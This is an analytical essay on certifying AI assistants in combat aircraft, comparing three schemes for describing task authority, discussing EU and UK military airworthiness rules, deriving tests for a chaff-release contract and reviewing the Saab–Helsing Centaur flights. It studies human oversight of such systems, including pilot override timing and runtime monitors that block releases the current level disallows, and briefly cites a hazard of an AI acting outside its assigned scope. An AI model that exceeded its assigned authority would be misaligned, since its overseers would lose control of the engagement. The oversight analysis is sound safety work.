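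By one practical test, the pattern of task allocation is predefined if an investigator could work out who held each task at every moment from the contract and the aircraft's ordinary data, without running the learned model. Rules that depend on fuel, altitude or remaining chaff pass this test and belong at 2A. A rule that depends on a learned estimate of the pilot's strain fails it, and an applicant would do better to assume 2B.

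Under this test, if the missile warning system also used a learned model, every rule triggered by an approaching missile would count as dynamic, even in an assistant that never spoke to its pilot. Much of EASA's guidance for 2B concerns shared awareness and argument, and would be of little use to such an assistant. Treating every written rule as predefined would avoid this, but a system could then take tasks from the pilot based on a doubtful judgement about the pilot's mental state and still be classed as 2A.

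Issue 02 doesn't resolve this question, and its wording may change. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March and that EASA's responses are still pending.

### Authority as a function

The storyboard is easier to check if each level is the value of a function:

A(task, time, conditions) = level

For example:

A(jamming, 16:06:30, radar tracking) = PACT 3

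A(jamming, 16:06:46, radar locked on) = PACT 4

The conditions include the fuel state, the remaining chaff, the phase of the mission and the estimate of the pilot's capacity. Time has to appear separately because the right level can depend on what has already happened. Dell interrupts the automatic evasive turn while the missile is still approaching. A rule based only on present conditions would start the turn again, against his control inputs. The contract therefore needs a rule that also depends on earlier events, such as "keep automatic evasion off for ten seconds after the pilot interrupts it".

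Writing out the function also exposes missing rules. For missile avoidance, fuel and strain are two conditions that can each be present or absent, which makes four cases:

| | Pilot coping | Pilot under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fuel | PACT 3 | Not specified |
| Fuel short | Unclear | PACT 2 |

It is unclear whether a fuel shortage alone lowers the level. ODIN detects the shortage before it detects Dell's strain, but lowers the level only after detecting both. Either the rule requires both conditions, or ODIN applies it late. The level for strain alone is unspecified. By analogy with flares and jamming, it might raise avoidance to PACT 4. A fuel shortage would then lower the level by two steps, and the strained pilot would have to fly the turn himself.

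Each scheme supplies different parts of this function. The 2000 scale supplies possible values but has no rule for choosing among them as conditions change. Its four functions also allow a separate description of how ODIN gathers and analyses information.

PACT also supplies values, and its contracts supply much of the rest, but the published examples leave out most of the memory that the function needs. They also describe some conditions loosely, such as "reduced pilot capacity", which lacks the clear boundary of "chaff remaining below 30 per cent".

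EASA supplies a fixed list of tasks in its allocation scheme and a simplified function with only two values, pilot and system. Of the three schemes, it covers conditions most thoroughly. An applicant has to define the operational domain, the conditions in which the system should work, with ranges for its parameters and any dependencies between them. For instance, the minimum height for an automatic turn might depend on speed. An applicant could use the same ranges to write much better triggers than "pilot under strain".

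The AI level records only the highest value the function can reach and omits the task, the time and the conditions, so a reader cannot tell from it what ODIN may do at 16:06:46.

### Verdict on the three tests

| Test | 2000 scale | PACT | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different levels for different tasks at the same moment | Pass, once the analyst has listed the tasks | Pass | The AI level fails; the pattern shows only who holds each task |
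| A change of level in flight | Partial: the numbers capture five of the six changes, but not the transition | Pass: captures all six, with little detail about the handover | The AI level fails; the pattern captures two of the six changes |
| Who or what may trigger a change, and which changes are barred | Fail | Pass, with gaps in return conditions, precedence and memory | Partial: bars tasks outside the scheme, but the applicant has to supply the triggers |

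The 2000 scale does not show flight control's move from advice on request to unprompted advice. An analyst could write it as a move from level 1 to level 4, but only by treating advice on request as no help at all. EASA's result on the second test would improve to four out of six if approval counted as a task. The drop in chaff release from PACT 5 to PACT 4 would still not show in the EASA levels, because ODIN decides and acts in both cases and only Dell's opportunity to object has changed.

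PACT does best on all three tests, but its designers wrote the storyboard to demonstrate it, so the events are ones that PACT can describe. In a story about Proxima, the pilot might reject route A, explain that another aircraft needs help, and work out a third route with the assistant. Under PACT, that would count as accepted advice at PACT 2, which would leave out most of what mattered in the exchange. A story from Parasuraman and colleagues might centre on a display that filtered out the second radar, and PACT would have no level for that unless the designers had made filtering a task.

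## Certifying a combat assistant

EASA is the only body behind the three schemes that approves aircraft, and it has no authority over combat aircraft. Article 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the law under which EASA works, excludes aircraft while they carry out military activities under a member state's control. It also excludes their engines, parts and equipment, and the people and organisations involved.

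Member states must still ensure that these flights take place with "due regard" to the regulation's safety objectives and, where appropriate, at a safe distance from other aircraft. This duty is much weaker than compliance, because a government only has to consider the objectives and manufacturers don't have to show EASA anything.

Under Article 2(6), a state can also choose to apply some of the civil rules to its military flights, but only the sections on airworthiness, aircrew, air operations and uncrewed aircraft. EASA's *FAQ n.70137* describes this opt-in as modular, so a state could include its helicopters and leave out its aeroplanes. It must apply each section it chooses in full, so it can't accept the civil rules for a design and keep its own for maintenance. The only condition is that the rules can be effectively applied, and the European Commission can make the state revoke or change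 its decision if they can't.

According to EASA, the main attraction of opting in is that other countries recognise the certificates, which lets aircraft move more freely and raises their market value. That may appeal to the owner of a rescue helicopter, but it offers much less to an air force with a fighter, since civil rules barely cover jammers or chaff. Even if a state opted in, the AI levels would not bind its fighters today, because Issue 02 is only guidance and NPA 2025-07 is still a proposal.

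### Who approves a combat aircraft

In the UK, which left the EASA system at the end of 2020, the Military Aviation Authority is responsible for certifying a combat assistant. The government set it up in 2010 after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan. It writes the military airworthiness rules and certifies new types of aircraft. Senior officers known as duty holders answer separately for the risk to life when their units fly those aircraft.

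EU countries have their own military authorities. Many of them base their rules on the European Military Airworthiness Requirements, which national authorities jointly wrote through the European Defence Agency. The requirements follow the structure of EASA's civil rules but have legal force only in countries that have adopted them. A company selling the same combat assistant to three countries may therefore have to satisfy three authorities, even if all three base their rules on the same text.

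### What defence guidance takes from EASA

The main British policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Its public text cites neither EASA nor the AI levels, but it replaces references to internal policy with a placeholder, so the internal version could refer to EASA. The policy's second part, which contains guidance, is not public either, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an AI ethics tool that the ministry's science laboratory helped create.

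JSP 936 refers to "levels of autonomy" without choosing a scale, but that omission matters less to a combat assistant than the requirements do. Developers must assess the system's impact on people at every autonomy level and analyse how people and AI divide the functions at each one. The analysis must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects, and it must support the safety case and legal reviews. The developers of an assistant like ODIN would therefore have to analyse both the default levels and any others to which a contract lets tasks move.

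The ministry also tells programmes to adopt civil standards where possible, check that they apply, and consult military standards for what it calls the "military delta". A programme may therefore use EASA's guidance but doesn't have to. However, AI under JSP 936 includes expert systems and knowledge-based systems, so JSP 936 would cover ODIN's original tactical adviser, which has no AI level under EASA's Issue 02.

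The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), written by a working group from defence ministries, manufacturers and research bodies, draws on EASA more directly. It adopts a W-shaped development process from Issue 02 and a draft industry standard, and extends it to symbolic AI. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds a second V for the AI. Engineers first train and verify a model on their own computers, then install it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.

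Its summary of Issue 02 names EASA's four groups of objectives but not the AI levels. The European Defence Agency's *Standards and Regulations Annex* (2025) lists the EASA roadmap and concept paper under "regulations", although neither is binding. The group therefore draws on EASA mostly for how to develop AI rather than how to describe the AI's authority.

The group's list of hazards does cover authority. One entry is an AI system that acts outside its assigned decision-making scope, which could cause people to lose control of an engagement. An engineer can detect this hazard only if someone has written down the assigned scope, and a PACT contract does that.

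### Six things a certifier needs

JSP 936 and ordinary safety engineering suggest six things that an approving authority should look for in a description of an assistant's authority:

1. A closed list of the levels each task can reach, so that any other level counts as a fault.
2. The hazards at each level. An error that a pilot can reject at PACT 2 may be fatal at PACT 5.
3. Every permitted change of level, with its trigger and a test that it works.
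4. A display from which the pilot can tell the current level.
5. Measurements showing that pilots can take a task back in the time available.
6. Evidence in proportion to the risk. The Ministry of Defence requires this, and adds that some applications are too risky for AI at all.

The scores below are a judgement based on what each scheme's published rules require. A good engineer could supply the missing items under any of the schemes.

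| Need | 2000 model | PACT | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of levels | Partial: ten levels, with no limit on which a task may reach | Yes | Partial: a closed list of tasks, but only two possible holders |
| Hazards at each level | Partial: asks about the consequences of wrong decisions | No | Partial: requires a safety assessment, but not one for each level of a task |
| Verified changes | No | Partial: records changes and triggers, but has no method of verification | Partial: asks for operating scenarios, but not for a list of triggers |
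| Display of the current level | No | Yes | Partial: covers what the user must understand, but has no levels for each task to display |
| Tested takeover | No | Partial: provides an override, but no test | Partial: expects the user to be able to intervene at Level 2, but sets no time limit |
| Evidence in proportion to risk | No | No | Yes |

PACT does best on the items that describe authority, and only EASA adjusts the required evidence to the risk. None of the schemes fully covers hazards, changes or takeover. These items depend most on the particular aircraft, so a general scheme could probably only list the questions to answer for each one.

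### From the chaff contract to a test

The chaff contract is short enough to follow from its wording to a test. Chaff release starts at PACT 5 and may drop to PACT 4, PACT 2 or PACT 0, and a supply below 30 per cent is one trigger. Suppose that this trigger leads to PACT 4, as it does in the storyboard, and that the level can only go down during a flight. If the aircraft carries 60 cartridges, 30 per cent is 18. An engineer might then write:

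- R1: Chaff release shall be at PACT 5, 4, 2 or 0, and at no other level.
- R2: When fewer than 18 cartridges remain, the task shall leave PACT 5 before the next release.
- R3: At PACT 4, the assistant shall announce each release, wait T seconds, and cancel the release if the pilot objects in that time.
- R4: The cockpit shall show and announce a new level within half a second.
- R5: No rule shall raise the level again during the flight.

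If each release uses four cartridges, one release can take the supply from 20 to 16, and the contract does not specify whether that release may finish. R2 lets it finish, so a squadron that wanted to keep the last 18 cartridges under the pilot's veto would need a stricter rule.

The main hazards come from giving the assistant too much autonomy or too little. If the task stays at PACT 5 for too long, the assistant may use the last chaff on a minor threat, leaving none for a missile. If the task drops too far, to PACT 2, the pilot may wait for an automatic release that never comes.

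A cartridge counter stuck at 40 would cause the first hazard. Engineers could guard against this by adding a second count, the number loaded minus the number released, and having the assistant use the lower of the two. A count that is too low does little harm under this rule, because it only moves the task to PACT 4, where the assistant still releases chaff if the pilot does not respond. JSP 936 requires developers to pass any new hazard from the use of AI to the system's wider safety process, which can lead to a new requirement such as this second count.

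Engineers can test the change from PACT 5 to PACT 4 on a bench without a pilot. The task should stay at PACT 5 with 18 cartridges left and drop to PACT 4 at 17. They would repeat the test with a counter that flickers between 17 and 18, and with a pilot who selects PACT 2 just as the level changes.

They would also attempt the changes that the contract bars. Six levels allow 30 changes. Only six of these are downward moves between the four permitted levels, which leaves 24 to attempt:

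- Fourteen start from a permitted level, and the software should refuse them.
- Ten start from PACT 1 or PACT 3, where the task should never be. The tester has to force the software into that level, as a memory fault might, and check that it returns to a permitted one and reports the fault.

The waiting time T in R3 has to come from tests with pilots. Let r be the time that nearly all pilots need to notice the announcement, decide and object. Let a be the longest delay after which the chaff still helps. The veto works only if

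r ≤ T ≤ a

If r is three seconds and a is four, a wait T of 3.5 seconds would work. If busy pilots need five seconds, no value of T works, because either the pilot can't object in time or the chaff is released too late. The designers would then have to shorten r with a better warning, or remove PACT 4 from the contract and accept a choice between automatic and manual release.

These pilots should be flying through an attack, because a pilot waiting for the announcement will react much faster than one watching a missile. After each trial, the researchers could ask the pilot what the assistant would have done if the pilot had said nothing. A wrong answer shows that the pilot was confused about the autonomy level, even if the trial ended well.

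The researchers would need to test 59 pilots without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of pilots can object in time. Few air forces could spare that many for one task, so the authority would probably have to accept a smaller trial and a generous margin in T. Under JSP 936, developers must also analyse and mitigate the differences between the test environment and the real one, such as a simulator's lack of sustained acceleration.

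### Why fewer settings help

If contracts limit each of five tasks to two levels instead of six, the number of possible combinations of levels falls from 7,776 (6⁵) to 32 (2⁵).

Using two levels instead of six reduces the number of possible changes between settings even more. With six levels, each of the five tasks can move to any of five other levels, so there are 25 possible changes from each of the 7,776 settings, or 194,400 in all. With two levels, there are five possible changes from each of the 32 settings, or 160 in all. At one minute per test, testing every change would take 135 days of continuous testing with six levels and less than three hours with two.

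An engineer can therefore test every setting and every single change in the smaller set, instead of arguing that a sample is enough. But even passing all these tests would not prove that the assistant is safe.

One reason is that each setting covers an unlimited number of situations. Height, speed, terrain and threats can all vary while the five levels stay the same. The assistant may change levels perfectly and still recommend a turn into a hill. JSP 936 requires tests across the full range of intended operating conditions, including its edges, and a demonstration that the assistant behaves safely outside it.

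The tasks also affect each other. Chaff slows down almost as soon as it leaves the aircraft, so many radars can tell it from an aircraft that is still approaching quickly. The beam manoeuvre makes the two harder to tell apart, because an aircraft flying at right angles to the radar is no longer approaching it. If chaff is at PACT 5 and the turn is at PACT 2, the assistant may release the chaff before the pilot has turned, and waste it. Each task would still pass its own tests, so somebody has to identify the dependency between them.

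Restrictions can create hazards too. Fixing every task at PACT 0 would leave only one combination of levels to test and no changes between levels, but the pilot would face the missile attack without help. A certifier should therefore consider both how much testing a restriction saves and how the barred level would have helped the pilot.

Finally, the European Defence Agency contrasts civil operations, where conditions are fairly stable, with military ones, where an adversary tries to mislead the system. In its example, the enemy covers missile batteries with vegetation overnight, and a learned model on a fighter no longer detects them. The contract's 32 settings are unchanged, but a rule triggered by detecting a missile battery may no longer work.

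### The case for combining the schemes

The scores suggest using the 2000 model to analyse functions, PACT to specify authority and EASA's guidance to select evidence. The missile avoidance manoeuvre shows how this might work.

Engineers use the 2000 model to separate detecting the missile, predicting its path, choosing a turn and flying it. They find that the warning system discards weak signals before the pilot sees them, and they add this to the task list because nobody had included it. They then write a PACT contract that keeps the turn at PACT 3, allows it to drop to PACT 2, and prohibits PACT 4 and 5.

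Under EASA's guidance, an assistant that flies the turn is at Level 2A if it contains a learned model. A wrong turn at 200 feet could destroy the aircraft, and a pilot who approves it in a hurry may not have checked for high ground, so the turn probably needs the highest assurance level. Issue 02 does not initially allow learned software at that level. The designers would have to use conventional software for the turn, or design the system so that an error in the learned part cannot reach the flight controls. They would need PACT as well as EASA's guidance, because the guidance does not specify whether the turn needs consent, and PACT alone would not lead them to restrict the learned software.

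PACT's age is a limited objection to the combination. It was designed for a single cockpit and 1990s software, and the published evidence for it consists mostly of demonstrations. But a contract is a table of permissions that doesn't depend on how the software works, and an engineer can add columns for return conditions and precedence. PACT's lack of assurance rules is a more serious gap, and is the reason for adding a second scheme.

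The objections to EASA's part are stronger. Civil safety assessments cover what a failure would do to an aircraft in civil use. A chaff dispenser that silently stops working could get the pilot killed during an attack, but it has no effect on an ordinary flight, so a civil assessment might require almost no evidence for the dispenser. The European Defence Agency's working group recognises this gap and wants military AI standards to cover risks to the mission as well as safety.

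EASA's rule that learned models stay frozen after approval is another problem, because the working group expects air forces to want some models retrained overnight. The group admits that repeating the full approval process could take too long, and that engineers and authorities still have to invent a quicker one. JSP 936 requires developers to test both old and new behaviour after each update, which is sensible but doesn't solve the problem of finishing approval overnight.

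The group also expects AI to shift some of the effort from checks during development to monitoring in flight. For example, a small conventional program could block any chaff release that the current PACT level does not allow, whatever the learned software outputs. The program could stay the same when the learned software is updated overnight, so engineers would not have to verify it again each time. It would not help if the updated model no longer recognised the missile battery.

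A military authority should therefore set the severity of each failure itself. British programmes already have defence standards for this: 00-056 for system safety and 00-055 for software. The ministry warns that 00-055 covers machine learning but may need additions for other kinds of AI. EASA's guidance would then be useful as a detailed list of questions about training data, learned models and what the pilot needs to understand, but the authority would not rely on it to select all the evidence. An assistant without learned software would hardly need the guidance.

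Keeping two schemes consistent also costs money, and mistakes are easy to miss. Suppose a squadron raises the avoidance manoeuvre from PACT 3 to PACT 4. This changes the hazards, but the system's AI level is still 2A. A team that repeated its safety assessment only when the AI level changed would miss the most important change in the contract. Any new permission in a contract therefore has to trigger a review, even if the AI level stays the same.

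Reviewing every squadron's contract before every mission would be impractical. The authority could instead approve the widest contract for which it has evidence and let squadrons remove permissions but not add them. Removals would still need a check, because if a squadron removes the change from PACT 2 back to PACT 3, a task that drops to PACT 2 stays there, and a pilot who later becomes overloaded gets no extra help with it.

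### The Gripen E and Centaur

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab and the German defence software company Helsing made three flights with Helsing's learned agent, Centaur, in a Gripen E fighter. Sweden's defence procurement agency funded the project. According to Saab's announcement that June, Centaur took control of the aircraft, flew complex manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. A test pilot was on board and could take back control.

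Saab described this authority in ordinary language and did not use a level from any of the three schemes. It maps fairly easily onto PACT. After the handover, manoeuvring was at PACT 5, because Centaur flew the aircraft and the pilot could interrupt. Firing was at PACT 2, because Centaur advised and the pilot acted.

EASA's scheme would put Centaur at Level 2A or higher. But Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, which only the draft Issue 03 of EASA's guidance covers. If the Swedish authority had used EASA's finished guidance to choose its evidence in 2025, it would have found no objectives written for this kind of agent. The combined scheme would therefore have been much more useful for describing Centaur's authority than for justifying it.

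Approval for three test flights is also much easier to get than certification for service. A test pilot knows when the agent will take control and has a plan for taking it back. The authority can restrict the flights to certain airspace, weather and manoeuvres. Squadron pilots would need the assistant to work without most of those restrictions.

Saab's announcement leaves out most of what a certifier would ask for. It doesn't give the lowest height at which Centaur could manoeuvre, the conditions that would end its control, how quickly the pilot could take over, or the evidence behind the approval to fly. Some of this is probably secret for good reasons, and a military authority can examine it in private.

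JSP 936 gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", which would include firing a missile, and the riskiest projects need approval from one of the ministry's most senior officials or from ministers. At PACT 2 the pilot decides whether to fire, but beyond visual range the pilot can't see the target and depends on sensors and displays. Unless the cue to fire came with the target's identity and the reasons for the shot, the pilot could do little except trust it.
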